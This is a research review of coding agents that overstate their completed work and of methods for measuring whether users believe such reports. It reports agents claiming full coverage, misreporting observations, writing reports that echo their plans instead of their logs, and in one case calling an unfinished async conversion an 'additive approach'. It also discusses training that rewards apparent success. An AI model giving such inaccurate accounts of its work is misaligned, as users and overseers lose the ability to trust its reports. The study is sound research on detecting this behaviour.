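The OverclaimBench rates do not describe ordinary coding sessions. The researchers developed the scenarios mainly by trying them on Claude Opus, and they chose large, interconnected collections partly because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behavior. The prompts also asked agents to say how they had scoped their reviews, which encourages statements about coverage that an agent might not otherwise make. All five tasks ask for reviews or briefs, not for the agent to build something, and the models tested predate Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra.

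Using a model as judge is probably a smaller problem here than it was for Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, because the judge was told which files the agent had skipped and only had to interpret the report's wording. The researchers had it judge each incomplete run eight times, and all eight verdicts agreed for 91% of the runs. Most of the disagreements were over whether a report had claimed full coverage or only implied it, which does not affect the combined rate of 80.4%. However, the judge could make the same mistake all eight times, so its consistency doesn't show that human readers would reach the same verdicts.

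### False claims in real sessions

Yang and colleagues (November 2026) provide the best evidence from work that nobody designed as a test. They sampled 500 sessions from SWE-chat, a collection of coding-agent sessions that developers chose to record in public projects. They took one report from each session where they could, and kept 435 reports that described work on a task. One researcher compared the claims in each report with the preceding conversation and log, and another verified the labels.

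Of the 162 reports (37.24%) with at least one unfaithful claim, 62 contained one and 100 contained more. A wrong count of to-do items is enough to put a report in this group, so 37% is not the share of reports that falsely announce a finished task. Longer reports also have more chances to contain an error. But the researchers left some claims unresolved and may have overlooked others, so the sample could contain more false claims than they found. Developers who abandon a session may also leave no log, which would keep some of the worst sessions out of the collection.

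To classify the errors, the researchers used a different set of 339 claims, each of which a user had challenged and the agent had then conceded. They sorted them into four categories, with some claims in more than one:

| Category | Share of claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated task success | 69.3% | An agent reports that all changes are in place, but some controls on the page still work the old way |
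| Misreported observations | 13.3% | An agent declares the code "all clean" on the strength of a line that shows only that a check ran |
| Faulty technical explanations | 12.4% | An agent blames one audio component for a silent player when nothing has singled it out |
| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | An agent says a fix is in a pull request that had merged an hour before the fix existed |

One case of overstated success closely resembles the invoicing export. An agent raised the default number of results that a service returned from 100 to 20,000 and told the user to refresh the page to see every high-severity and critical finding. The agent did make the edit, but the page requested 100 results each time, which overrode the new default. Checking only the changed line would not have revealed the error.

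These shares come from false claims that users noticed and agents admitted, so they may not hold for false claims that nobody challenged. For example, users can easily notice that a feature doesn't work but may never question a plausible technical explanation. Resolving the errors that users caught took a median of three more user messages and about six minutes of recorded agent time, and one case in ten took more than half an hour.

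### Automating the check

Yang and colleagues also built FaithDetector, which uses GPT-6 Astra to extract claims from a report and look for the four kinds of error. They used 2,356 human-labeled claims to compare it with simply asking the same model to find unfaithful claims.

FaithDetector found 87% of the unfaithful claims, compared with 60% for the plain request, and 91% of its alarms were correct, compared with 79%. Its macro-F1 score, which combines detection and false alarms across faithful and unfaithful claims, was 93.06%, compared with 80.42%. In one case, it flagged an agent that had promised "infinite scroll" but built a "Load more" button. In another, it flagged an agent for not confirming the existence of a file that an installation command normally creates, although the human labelers had accepted this.

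The share of the detector's alarms that are correct depends partly on how often agents make unfaithful claims. The published scores imply that about a fifth of the claims in this sample were unfaithful, and that the detector wrongly flagged about 2% of the faithful ones. If only 2% of an agent's claims were unfaithful, the same detector would flag 17 unfaithful claims and 22 faithful ones in every 1,000, so more than half of its alarms would be false. A team that adopts such a detector for a new agent should therefore label a fresh sample by hand. Researchers estimating completion need a separate calibration set for each agent for the same reason.

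### Short reports and abandoned plans

Checking a report's claims does not show how much work the report left out. Reports typically mention only about one action in eleven. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, who also used SWE-chat, found that leaving out even more than usual is a weak sign that something went wrong. In sessions where developers later changed or removed the agent's code, the share of actions missing from the report was only about 1.6 percentage points higher than in other sessions.

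They also asked whether a report describes what the agent did or what it had planned to do. They reduced the plan, the log and the report to sequences of six types of action, such as reading, writing and running commands. They then measured how much of the report's sequence appeared, in order, in each of the other two:

plan resemblance = (steps shared with the plan − steps shared with the log) / steps in the report

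If a report has four steps, three of which appear in order in the plan and two in the log, the score is (3 − 2) / 4 = 0.25. Across 2,327 sessions the median score was zero, so reports did not generally match the plan better than the log. But the further an agent had departed from its plan, the more its report tended to match the plan rather than the log (rank correlation 0.55).

If this pattern is real, it is a problem for users who approved a plan and then read a report that seems to confirm it. But the method may produce some of the correlation. A log with few types of action will share fewer steps with both the plan and the report, which raises both the measured departure from the plan and the resemblance score. Controlling for the lengths of the three sequences changed the result little, but length doesn't measure how varied the actions were.

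### Agents that misjudge their own success

An agent can also write a false report because it has misjudged its own work. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* found overconfidence in GPT-5.2-Codex and the two other models it studied. When a second agent judged the finished changes, Gemini 3 Pro's average estimated chance of success was 77%, but only 22% of its changes passed the tests. Claude Opus 4.5's average estimate was 61%, and 27% of its changes passed.

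The estimates also did little to separate successful changes from failed ones. When one of each was picked at random, the three models' estimates ranked the successful change higher 51% to 58% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Estimates that agents made before starting work were slightly better, perhaps because a plausible-looking change raises an agent's estimate even when the change is wrong, but with 100 tasks the difference could be chance.

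Telling the second agent to look for bugs lowered its estimates. On one task, the ordinary reviewer gave a failing one-line change an 85% chance of being correct, while the one told to look for bugs found that a later step would discard the new field and gave the change 25%. For GPT-5.2-Codex, however, the instruction lowered estimates about equally for good and bad changes, so it did not make the model better at telling them apart.

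The true gap is probably somewhat smaller than these figures suggest. The tasks came from SWE-bench Pro before Dan and colleagues repaired it, so the tests may have rejected some correct changes. The estimates also came from a separate agent answering a direct question, and the study did not examine what the working agents told users. Still, an agent this overconfident could mistakenly report success with nothing in its log to contradict it, and a count of overclaims would miss that report.

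### Why agents might overstate their work

In Redwood Research's essay, Ryan Greenblatt proposes that training has taught agents to seek apparent success through a collection of habits that make work look finished, sometimes at the expense of finishing it. Greenblatt doubts that this amounts to deliberate sabotage or a single coherent goal.

The proposed cause is the way companies reward models during training. On tasks that are hard to check, a grader often can't tell real success from apparent success, so both earn the same reward. Apparent success usually takes less work, and admitting a gap may lower the model's score. Over many rounds, training would reinforce skipping the difficult parts and leaving them out of the report.

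In an example from Greenblatt, Claude Opus 4.5 was supposed to convert a program to asynchronous code, which can start one operation while waiting for another. It wrote new versions of most functions but left the program using the old ones. The existing tests still passed because they tested code that had not changed. The model described this as an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for compatibility. Greenblatt had to ask directly whether it had carried out the conversion before it said that it had not.

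People who replied to the essay mostly accepted these observations but disagreed about what they meant. An employee of an AI company argued that current models do not scheme or persistently pursue harmful goals, and that they generally admit mistakes when asked. Greenblatt agreed with much of this. Another reader thought many of the failures fell somewhere between bad motives and limited ability. Others pointed out that people in large organizations also exaggerate their work, because looking competent gets them promoted. Some suggested that companies could train models on complaints that arrive weeks later, when hidden faults have come to light. One reader thought the essay was too generous and that the behavior fits an AI trying as hard as it can to earn reward.

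The objection about ability matters most for measurement. An agent that loses track of which files it has opened can leave the same log and write the same report as one that deliberately hides which files it didn't open. Smyth and colleagues leave intent out of their definition of an overclaim, so their results cannot show which explanation is right.

OverclaimBench and real sessions now provide good evidence of the behavior, but nobody has yet directly tested whether training rewards cause it. Smyth and colleagues cite OpenAI's explanation that an earlier model, o3, made false claims about its actions because graders had rewarded attempts that looked successful. OpenAI then trained models on impossible tasks and rewarded them for admitting failure. The GPT-5.6 models came after that change, yet their reports were misleading in 93.6% of incomplete OverclaimBench runs. The training may still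 have helped, but nobody has published the same test on versions of those models without it.

Smyth and colleagues suggest that training could also produce the behavior without any grader being fooled. If the training tasks were easy enough that models always did what they reported, nothing would have taught them that the work mattered more than the claim. A gap between what they reported and what they did would appear only later, on longer or more tedious tasks. Training two copies of a model on the same hard tasks could help separate the two explanations, if one copy's grader saw only the final report and the other's also saw the log. If rewards for convincing reports are the cause, the first copy should overclaim more.

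In an April 2026 essay, Greenblatt gave a 70% chance that the problem would be greatly reduced within a year on comparably demanding work, and a 45% chance that it would almost disappear. Greenblatt expected similar behavior to persist on tasks where even experts struggle to judge the result.

### Scores in system cards

Model developers have begun to measure false reports and publish the results in system cards, which describe how they tested a model. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic's cards for its Claude 5 models report scores for "false completion claims", and OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviors in its coding traffic.

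In a review of Anthropic's June *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Digital Applied (2026) gives the rate of dishonest code summaries as 4.6% for Fable 5, down from 65.2% for the older Claude Sonnet 4.6. In OverclaimBench, however, Fable 5 falsely claimed a complete review in 39% of its runs, and in 74% of the runs where it had left files untouched. The two results need not conflict, because they come from different tasks and count different things. A low score that a company reports on one test is therefore a poor guide to how often a model will overclaim on long, tedious work.

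Anthropic reported in a September card that Mythos 5.1 was less honest under pressure than recent Claude models, more often following instructions to lie. Users of coding agents rarely give such instructions, so this result is weak evidence of how often the model overclaims unprompted.

### From a misleading report to a mistaken user

None of these studies shows that a user believed a false report. OverclaimBench had no users, and "misleading" describes the report's wording, not its effect on a reader. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich tested how much of the log a report conveys, but with a language model in place of a human reader. The users in Yang and colleagues' disputed cases had, by definition, stopped believing the claim, and the sample of 435 reports included no record of what anyone thought.

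The missing information could greatly change the result. Suppose users received the reports from all 774 incomplete OverclaimBench runs. Of these reports, 622 were misleading, and in the other 152 the agent admitted that the work was incomplete. If users believed half of the misleading reports and misread a tenth of the admissions, they would think 42% of the incomplete runs were complete. If they instead believed nine in ten of the misleading reports, the figure would be 74%.

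## Recording what users believe and scoring the error

To replace such guesses with data, researchers have to ask users what they believe, in terms precise enough to compare with the ground truth.

### What to ask, and when

The best time to ask users whether the work is complete is at hand-off, when they have stopped checking and are about to merge the code, deploy it or move on. Before then, they may still be making up their minds, and later a crash or a customer's complaint may already have corrected them. The question should refer to the written requirements. "Does the work now meet every requirement on the list?" is better than "Are you happy with the result?" because a user can be happy with work that they know is incomplete.

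Researchers should ask users whether the work meets every requirement on the list, yes or no, and then how likely they think that is, from 0% to 100%. The yes-or-no answer is easy to count, and the probability shows whether a user is nearly certain or only leans towards yes. Researchers can then ask about each requirement separately. The owner of the invoicing website might be 99% sure that the button appears but only 70% sure that the file contains every invoice.

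Asking about both the whole task and each requirement also shows whether a user's answers are consistent. Users should not be more confident that all the requirements are met than they are about the one they doubt most. If faults in the five requirements are unrelated, a user who is 90% sure of each should be 59% sure of all five. The whole-task question has to come first because going through the requirements may change the user's mind.

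Users should not learn how their earlier tasks turned out until they have answered every question. Stone and Opel (2000) gave people one of two kinds of feedback while training them to judge probabilities. Feedback on their performance reduced overconfidence but did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Feedback about the subject matter improved that ability but made them more overconfident. Telling users their results partway through a study could therefore change one part of their judgment and leave another unchanged or worse.

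### Confidence ratings

In many studies, participants rate their confidence instead of giving a probability. Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, gave 86 Python programmers short checks that a language model had written to test what a function returns. The programmers said whether each check was correct and rated their confidence from 0 to 5. They correctly judged 74% of the correct checks and 49% of the incorrect ones, and their average confidence was about 4 for both kinds.

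These ratings show that users' confidence did little to predict their errors, but they don't show how overconfident users were. A rating of 4 out of 5 doesn't mean the user expects to be right 80% of the time, and one person's 4 may be another's 3. Dissanayake and colleagues used a five-point scale, which has the same limitation. Ratings are quick to give and rank tasks by confidence, which is enough for some of the measures below. To find out whether users are right as often as they expect, researchers have to ask for probabilities.

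### Paying for honest probabilities

Users may give careless probabilities, or exaggerate to look decisive. Researchers can discourage this by paying for accuracy, provided the payment rule doesn't reward exaggeration. For example, suppose a user thinks there is a 70% chance that a task is finished. If the payment is proportional to the probability they gave to the actual outcome, they will earn the most on average by claiming to be 100% sure it is finished.

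A proper scoring rule gives people their best average score when they report what they really think. The best-known example, the Brier score, comes from weather forecasting. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) wanted a score that would give forecasters no reason to hedge or game it. For a yes-or-no question, the score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where a finished task counts as 1 and an unfinished one as 0. Scores run from 0 to 1, and lower is better. Brier's original version also added the squared error for the opposite outcome, which doubles every score.

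If the user who privately thinks 70% reports a probability r, their expected score is:

0.7 × (1 − r)² + 0.3 × r² = 0.21 + (r − 0.7)²

The last term is zero only when r is 0.7, so an honest report gives the best (lowest) expected score, 0.21. Reporting 0.5 would raise it to 0.25, and reporting 1 would raise it to 0.30.

Participants don't need to understand the algebra. Moore and Healy (2008), in *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, paid students by a rule of this kind for predicting their quiz scores, and told them, "You get paid the most when you honestly report your best guesses". A student could have guaranteed $4 by predicting a score of zero and getting every question wrong. But a good score could earn up to $25, and very few students seem to have tried to cheat this way. A user in a coding study could similarly leave a task obviously broken and predict failure with certainty, so finishing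 the task should pay much more than predicting the result.

Paying users for accurate answers also gives them a reason to check the work more carefully than they would in their own jobs, a side effect that is harder to remove. Their answers may be honest but reflect more care than users normally take. Paying some participants a flat fee would show how much difference this makes. The scoring rule also assumes that people care only about their average earnings, so those who dislike risk may move their answers towards 50%.

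### Why acceptance is not belief

Accepting or merging work leaves a record, so it can be tracked without asking users anything. But people also accept work they have doubts about. Some of the people Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed knew they were letting low-priority work through without evaluating it, and one called this a problem of discipline rather than awareness. Counting each of these acceptances as a belief that the task was complete would exaggerate illusory completion. A user can also be convinced that a task is finished but unable to merge it until a colleague approves it.

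Acceptance is still worth recording alongside the stated belief. If users say they are 95% sure but regularly keep the old version running as a fallback, researchers have some reason to doubt the 95%.

### When asking makes users check

Asking users whether a task is complete can change what they believe. For example, a user about to merge an invoice export may reread the requirements when asked and discover that invoices are missing. The study then records a correct belief that the user would not have formed in normal work. Asking about each requirement is most likely to cause this, because the questions also serve as a checklist. Researchers can lock the code and the project before asking, but users who expect the same questions after the next task may check that task more carefully.

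To measure how much asking users about their beliefs changes their behavior, researchers can question a random subset of users. They then compare the two groups on measures such as time spent checking before hand-off, number of tests run and number of unfinished tasks handed off. Suppose that users who answer questions hand off 40% of their unfinished tasks, and the others hand off 50%. Asking would then have made users more careful, and their stated beliefs would understate how often users who aren't asked are wrong. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, a study needs about 385 unfinished tasks in each group, and more if each user contributes several.

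Randomizing users is better than randomizing individual tasks, since someone who has answered questions about one task will probably expect them after the next. Users who aren't questioned after each task can get a single surprise question after their last one, which measures a belief that no earlier question has influenced.

The experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues shows why it matters to have a comparison group that isn't asked for ratings. All 36 participants rated their confidence and thoroughness after every task. They found and fixed 28% of the silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second. Before the second round, they had practiced on three tasks and seen their results. Answering the rating questions may also have contributed to the improvement, but without a comparison group, that effect can't be separated from the effects of practice and feedback.

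### Four rates from one table

Once researchers have the ground truth and the yes-or-no answers, they can place each task in one of four groups. Suppose a study covers 200 tasks:

| | User believes finished | User believes unfinished | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actually finished | 114 | 6 | 120 |
| Actually unfinished | 46 | 34 | 80 |
| Total | 160 | 40 | 200 |

Four rates summarize the table:

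- **Completion rate (π)** is the share of tasks actually finished: 120 / 200 = 60%.
- **Correct-belief rate (H)** is the share of finished tasks that users believe finished: 114 / 120 = 95%.
- **False-belief rate (F)** is the share of unfinished tasks that users believe finished: 46 / 80 = 57.5%.
- **Overestimation gap (G)** is the share believed finished minus the share actually finished: 80% − 60% = 20 percentage points.

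The gap follows from the other three rates. The tasks that users believe finished consist of finished tasks they judged correctly, πH, and unfinished tasks they misjudged, (1 − π)F. Subtracting the completion rate gives:

G = πH + (1 − π)F − π = (1 − π)F − π(1 − H)

In the example, this is 0.4 × 0.575 − 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.23 − 0.03 = 0.20. Unfinished tasks that users believed were finished add 23 percentage points, and finished tasks that they doubted subtract 3.

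Users can judge poorly and still produce a small gap, because the two errors cancel. If users had believed that 24 of the 80 unfinished tasks were finished and doubted 24 of the 120 finished ones, the gap would be zero, even though 48 of the 200 beliefs were wrong. Reporting only G, or only the average of users' estimates, would hide these errors.

The 46 cases of illusory completion are 23% of all tasks, 57.5% of unfinished tasks and, if users accept exactly the tasks they believe are finished, 29% of the 160 accepted tasks. The 29% is the relevant rate for a manager deciding how far to trust accepted work. The 57.5% is the better measure of users' judgment because it doesn't automatically fall when the agent finishes more tasks. With only 80 unfinished tasks, though, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 47% to 68%, and the range is wider if a few users supplied most of the tasks.

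### Separating sensitivity from bias

A false-belief rate of 57.5% could mean that users can't tell finished work from unfinished work, or that they see some difference but call almost everything finished. Signal detection theory separates these possibilities.

The theory assumes that each task gives the user an impression of how finished it is. Finished tasks look more finished on average than unfinished ones, but impressions vary, so the two groups overlap. The user says "finished" whenever the impression is above some threshold. Lowering the threshold raises both H and F. H can rise while F falls only if the impressions overlap less, for example because the user ran a more revealing test.

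*Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) gives formulas for both parts of the judgment. The formulas use the function z, which converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations from the middle of a normal curve. Here z(0.95) is 1.645 and z(0.575) is 0.189.

Sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F) = 1.645 − 0.189 ≈ 1.46

Response bias: c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2 = −(1.645 + 0.189) / 2 ≈ −0.92

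A sensitivity of zero would mean that users could not tell finished work from unfinished work. A sensitivity of 1.46 means that the average finished task looks better to them than the average unfinished one by about one and a half standard deviations. A bias of zero would mean that users favored neither answer, and the negative value here means they lean towards "finished".

If these users kept the same sensitivity but shifted their threshold to remove the bias, they would wrongly believe that about 19 unfinished tasks were finished, down from 46. But they would also doubt about 28 finished tasks, up from 6, so total errors would fall only from 52 to 47. Greater sensitivity could reduce both kinds of error.

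Some bias towards "finished" is sensible when most tasks are finished and rechecking takes time, but the users in the example go further. An impression at their threshold is about 3.8 times as likely to come from an unfinished task as from a finished one. Since finished tasks are 1.5 times as common, the odds are roughly 2.5 to 1 that such a task is unfinished, yet the users still accept it. This would be reasonable only if doubting a finished task were about 2.5 times as bad as accepting an unfinished one.

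The distinction affects which remedy is likely to work. Stanislaw and Todorov note that factory inspectors often detect fewer faulty items as a shift goes on, usually because their threshold has moved rather than because they have become worse at seeing faults. A general warning that agents make mistakes may similarly move a user's threshold without making faults easier to see.

For the programmers' judgments in the experiment by Kaufman and colleagues, the same calculation gives an H of 74% and an F of 51%, so d′ is about 0.62 and c is about −0.33. These programmers were much worse at telling good from bad than the users in the invented example, but leaned less towards approval. The figures are approximate because they pool people who may have used different thresholds.

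When researchers calculate sensitivity for each user, they will often get rates of exactly 0% or 100%, for which z is infinite. Stanislaw and Todorov describe a common correction, which adds 0.5 to the number of "finished" answers and 1 to the number of tasks before calculating each rate. A user who answered "finished" for all 12 of their finished tasks would then have an H of 12.5 / 13, or about 96%.

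The formulas also assume that impressions of finished and unfinished tasks both follow normal curves with the same spread. That is doubtful for coding work, where some unfinished tasks crash at once and others look perfect. If the 34 unfinished tasks users caught were all obvious failures and the 46 they missed all had silent defects, the sensitivity would still be 1.46, even though users had caught no silent defects. Reports of H and F therefore need a breakdown of how visible the faults were.

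### Calibration curves

Probability answers make it possible to check whether users are right as often as they expect. Suppose that users in the 200-task study chose among four probabilities:

| Probability that the task is finished | Number of tasks | Actually finished | Share finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 100 | 78 | 78% |
| 80% | 60 | 36 | 60% |
| 40% | 25 | 5 | 20% |
| 10% | 15 | 1 | 7% |

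A calibration curve plots the share of tasks finished against the probability users gave. For perfectly calibrated users, every point would lie on the diagonal, where the two are equal. Here every point lies below it, so the users were too optimistic at each level. The last point is very uncertain, since with 15 tasks the true share could be anywhere from about 1% to 30%. Researchers should therefore report the number of tasks behind each point and decide how to group the probabilities before seeing the results.

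Curves like this are common in other fields. According to Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), people who gave an answer a 90% chance of being correct were typically right only about 75% of the time. In some studies, people were wrong about 20% of the time when they called an answer absolutely certain, and they were willing to bet money on those answers. In 85 forecasts that Brier analyzed, it rained only half the time when the forecast probability of rain was 80% or higher.

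A judgment can be well calibrated without being useful. A user who said 60% about every task in the example would be perfectly calibrated but would have no idea which tasks to reopen. The average Brier score reflects both calibration and the ability to tell finished tasks from unfinished ones. That user would score 0.24, and the users in the table score 0.214, only slightly better. If they had sorted the tasks into the same four groups but given the true share of finished tasks in each group as their probability, they would have scored about 0.18. Their optimism therefore cancelled much of the improvement they could have gained from telling the tasks apart.

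The same answers can test the sensitivity measure's assumption that the two sets of impressions follow normal curves with the same spread. If they do, d′ should be the same at either threshold, apart from chance variation. Counting both 80% and 95% as "finished" reproduces the earlier rates and a d′ of 1.46. Counting only 95% gives an H of 65%, an F of 27.5% and a d′ of 0.98, so a single d′ would misdescribe these users.

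A safer summary is the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots H against F at every threshold. The area equals the chance that users would give a randomly chosen finished task a higher probability than a randomly chosen unfinished one, counting ties as half. Joining the points with straight lines gives an area of about 0.75 in this example. Five-point ratings also work, because the area depends only on the order of the answers.

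### Why hard tasks make people look overconfident

Psychologists have repeatedly found that people seem overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, a pattern called the hard-easy effect. On knowledge questions with two possible answers, people usually switch from overconfidence to underconfidence when they get about 75% right. In a coding study, the equivalent would be users overestimating completion when most tasks are unfinished and underestimating it when nearly all are finished.

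The overestimation gap can produce this pattern even if users' judgment never changes. Rearranging its formula gives:

G = F − π(1 − H + F)

With H at 95% and F at 57.5%, the gap is 45 points when only 20% of tasks are finished. It shrinks as the tasks get easier, reaching about −2 points when 95% are finished. In *The disutility of the hard-easy effect in choice confidence*, Merkle derived mathematically when this hard-easy effect appears in choice questions and concluded that all types of judges show it in almost all realistic situations. Finding it in a new study is therefore weak evidence about how users think.

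Measurement can exaggerate users' underconfidence about easy tasks and overconfidence about hard ones. Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000), in *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research*, identify several ways this happens, one of which is that answers can't go below 0% or above 100%. Suppose a user correctly senses a 90% chance that an easy task is finished, but their answer is equally likely to be 20 points too low, exactly right or 20 points too high. Since they can't answer 110%, their answers are 70%, 90% and 100%, which average 87%. For a hard task with a true chance of 10%, the same errors give 0%, 10% and 30%, which average 13%. The user judged both chances correctly, so random errors alone produce the apparent bias.

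Luck in the sample has a similar effect, because researchers use the completion rate both to decide which tasks were easy and to calculate the error. For example, an agent with a long-run completion rate of 75% might, by chance, finish 16 of 20 tasks in two batches and 14 of 20 in two others. Users who expect 75% would then appear underconfident by 5 points in the "easy" batches and overconfident by 5 points in the "hard" ones, even though their expectation was correct. Researchers can avoid this by using half of the tasks in each batch to judge its difficulty and the other half to measure the error.

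Noise can also make the same data support opposite conclusions. In *Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence*, Erev et al. (1994) reanalyzed three studies and found overconfidence when they grouped judgments by the probability people had stated, but underconfidence when they grouped them by the actual probability. They reproduced both results with a model that adds random error to people's true judgments. When users say tasks are 95% likely to be finished, some of those estimates are too high by chance, so fewer than 95% of the tasks turn out to be finished. But among tasks that really have a 95% chance of being finished, some estimates are too low by chance, so the average estimate is below 95%.

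A calibration curve that falls below the diagonal at the top is therefore weak evidence of biased thinking. Researchers can estimate how noisy the answers are by asking about some tasks again after an interval in which the user learns nothing new. They can then check whether that much noise alone would produce the curve.

Researchers dispute how much real overconfidence remains after such corrections. When Juslin and colleagues reviewed studies of two-choice knowledge questions and controlled for scale ends and the shared completion rate, the hard-easy effect almost disappeared. Harvey (1997) objected that those who explain overconfidence as a by-product of random error use the word to mean something different from what psychologists had set out to explain. The cause of overconfidence doesn't change the damage to a company that has deployed an incomplete export, but it matters to anyone hoping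 to train users out of a bias, because training may achieve little if the apparent bias is mostly noise.

The choice of tasks can also make sensible users look overconfident. *Probabilistic Mental Models* proposes that people who can't settle a question from memory and simple logic rely on cues that usually point to the right answer. For a coding task, passing tests would be such a cue. If researchers choose mostly tasks where the tests pass but the code is wrong, a cue that works well in everyday use will fail repeatedly. In their review, Juslin and colleagues found a difference in overconfidence between selected and representative sets of questions that difficulty alone could not explain. A study built around such tasks can measure how well users detect the defects, but its overall gap between belief and correctness does not describe ordinary work.

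### Three meanings of overconfidence

Moore and Healy found that researchers had used "overconfidence" for three different things:

- **Overestimation** is believing that a performance was better than it was, as when a user thinks that eight tasks are finished and only six are.
- **Overplacement** is wrongly believing oneself better than other people, for example at spotting an agent's mistakes.
- **Overprecision** is being too sure that one's belief is accurate, as when a user is 90% sure that between seven and nine tasks are finished, but ranges like that contain the true number much less than 90% of the time.

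To measure all three, they gave 82 students 18 trivia quizzes with ten questions each. After each quiz, before seeing the correct answers, the students estimated the probability of each possible score for themselves. They did the same for the score of a randomly chosen earlier participant.

| Quizzes | Average score | Average estimate of own score | Overestimation | Overplacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
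| Easy | 8.86 | 8.64 | −0.22 | 0.48 |
| Medium | 5.92 | 5.93 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| Hard | 0.71 | 1.50 | 0.79 | −1.36 |

On hard quizzes, students overestimated their scores but wrongly thought they had done worse than others. On easy quizzes, they made the opposite errors. Overprecision appeared at every level of difficulty. Across all their predictions, ranges that should have contained the true score about 90% of the time contained it 73% of the time. They did not get steadily better at estimating their scores over the 18 rounds.

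Moore and Healy attribute errors in estimation to incomplete information. Someone who only roughly knows how a quiz went will sensibly move their estimate towards what they had expected. Suppose users expect an agent to finish 70% of its tasks and give this expectation the same weight as what they see. If the agent finishes 40% of a hard batch, they will estimate 55%, and if it finishes 90% of an easy batch, they will estimate 80%. They overestimate in the first case and underestimate in the second, even if they have no wish to believe the work is good.

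The students' earlier expectations influenced their estimates of another person's score more than their estimates of their own, because they knew less about how the other person had done. Users of coding agents may be in a similar position, since they judge work they did not do and mostly did not watch. If so, their beliefs about a particular task will depend heavily on what they already expected of the agent, so a study should record that expectation before the work begins.

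Asking about one task at a time can't separate overestimation from overprecision. A user who is 95% sure that an unfinished task is finished has both overrated the work and been too sure of that judgment. Moore and Healy recommend asking about a whole set. After ten tasks, for example, users could give a probability for each possible number of finished tasks, from zero to ten. Comparing the average of that distribution with the number actually finished measures overestimation. Comparing the width of the distributions with the size of the errors, across many users, measures overprecision. Questions about each task are still necessary, because a user can get the total right while being wrong about which tasks are finished.

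## Testing users with planted defects

To study false beliefs about task completion, researchers need unfinished tasks, but current agents finish most tasks that are specified well enough to grade. Researchers can plant defects instead. They give users agent output with known faults and let them read it, run it and question the agent about it. They record whether users find each fault and how sure they are that the work is complete. Many users can receive the same faulty code, so differences between their beliefs don't come from differences in the agent's work.

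In the invoicing example, researchers would prepare one export that fetches every batch and another that stops at 100 invoices, then give each user one of the two at random. The study needs the correct version too, because otherwise a user who rejected everything would get a perfect score.

An earlier study of code-completion tools lacked this control. In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022) gave 33 of their 47 participants an assistant based on OpenAI's Codex model and asked all 47 to solve the same security-related problems. Participants with the assistant wrote insecure code more often than the others on four of the five problems analysed, yet on all five they rated their answers as more secure, on average, than the others did. On one problem, 36% of the assisted group and 7% of the others left a database open to SQL injection,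 an attack that inserts commands into a query. Because the flaws weren't planted, every solution was different and two raters had to judge each one by hand. The assistant may also have affected both the code and the participants' judgment of it, and the comparison can't separate these effects.

### Choosing the faults

A planted silent defect has to break a written requirement, pass the checks that users can see, and be discoverable with the tools they have. For each of their defects, Dissanayake and colleagues specified the test that would expose it. One function totaled the charges for each member of a club but ignored refunds. A user could discover this by entering a charge and an equal refund, which should total zero.

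Language models can also write the faults. Pădurean, Mahapatra and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose*, did this for 917 students in an introductory programming course. Whenever the students' AI assistant wrote code that passed hidden tests, the software prompted the same model for five versions with a realistic bug. Students received the first version that compiled but failed the tests. One bug counted every negative number twice. The students saw which test had failed, so the faults were visible. To create silent faults, researchers would need a second set of tests whose results users can't see, and would keep only versions that passed the first set and failed the second.

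Planted bugs may be easier to deal with than a model's own mistakes. When the first faulty code in a session contained a planted bug, the student's next attempt succeeded 90% of the time, compared with 51% when the mistake was the model's own. Students who edited the code changed a median of 4 characters when the bug was planted and 24 when it wasn't. The comparison makes planted bugs look easier, because students saw them only after the model had already solved the problem. Still, a small bug in otherwise correct code is a poor substitute for code written by an agent that misunderstood the request.

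It is safer to base planted defects on faults that agents actually leave behind. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) collected 170 confirmed silent failures from 1,030 runs in which agents repaired code, and sorted them into omission, inadequacy and introduction. In the invoicing example, an agent might leave out the permission check, write one that covers only some accounts, or create a new way around an existing one. Researchers could plant each type about as often as agents produce it. The collection covers only security, so a study of ordinary features would need its own set of faults.

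Researchers also have to decide how the agent responds when a user asks it to check its work. A live model may find the planted fault and report it, while a scripted reply that everything is fine gives the user a false assurance as well as faulty code. The choice affects how many users find the fault, so researchers should report it.

### How often to plant them

*Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) studies the prevalence effect, in which people miss more targets when targets are rare. When few images show an abnormal white blood cell, people looking for these cells answer "no" more readily and miss more of them. Users who rarely see a faulty result from their agent may similarly come to accept almost everything. If so, a study that plants faults in most of its tasks will make users look more careful than they normally are.

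Realistic fault rates require many more participants, though. Dissanayake and colleagues put a silent defect in one task out of three, so 36 people doing six tasks each gave them 72 chances to observe a miss. With a defect in one task out of twenty, they would have needed 240 people to get the same number. One compromise is to vary the fault rate between groups, such as one in three and one in ten, and measure how much the share of missed faults rises as faults become rarer.

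Warnings, like frequent faults, make users more suspicious. Pădurean and colleagues told students beforehand that the model was likely to make mistakes. That suits a debugging lesson but not a measurement of what unsuspecting users believe.

### Debriefing participants

Users who know that researchers have planted faults can't search for them as they normally would, so these studies usually withhold part of their purpose. Perry and colleagues first told participants only that they would solve security-related programming problems. Afterwards, the researchers explained that they would check the answers for security mistakes, and discussed the implications of working with the assistant.

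Before debriefing participants, researchers should ask them what they thought the study was about. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) gave participants a surprise second task and afterwards asked whether they had expected it. Only 16% had. Asking the same about planted defects would let researchers compare users who suspected something with those who did not.

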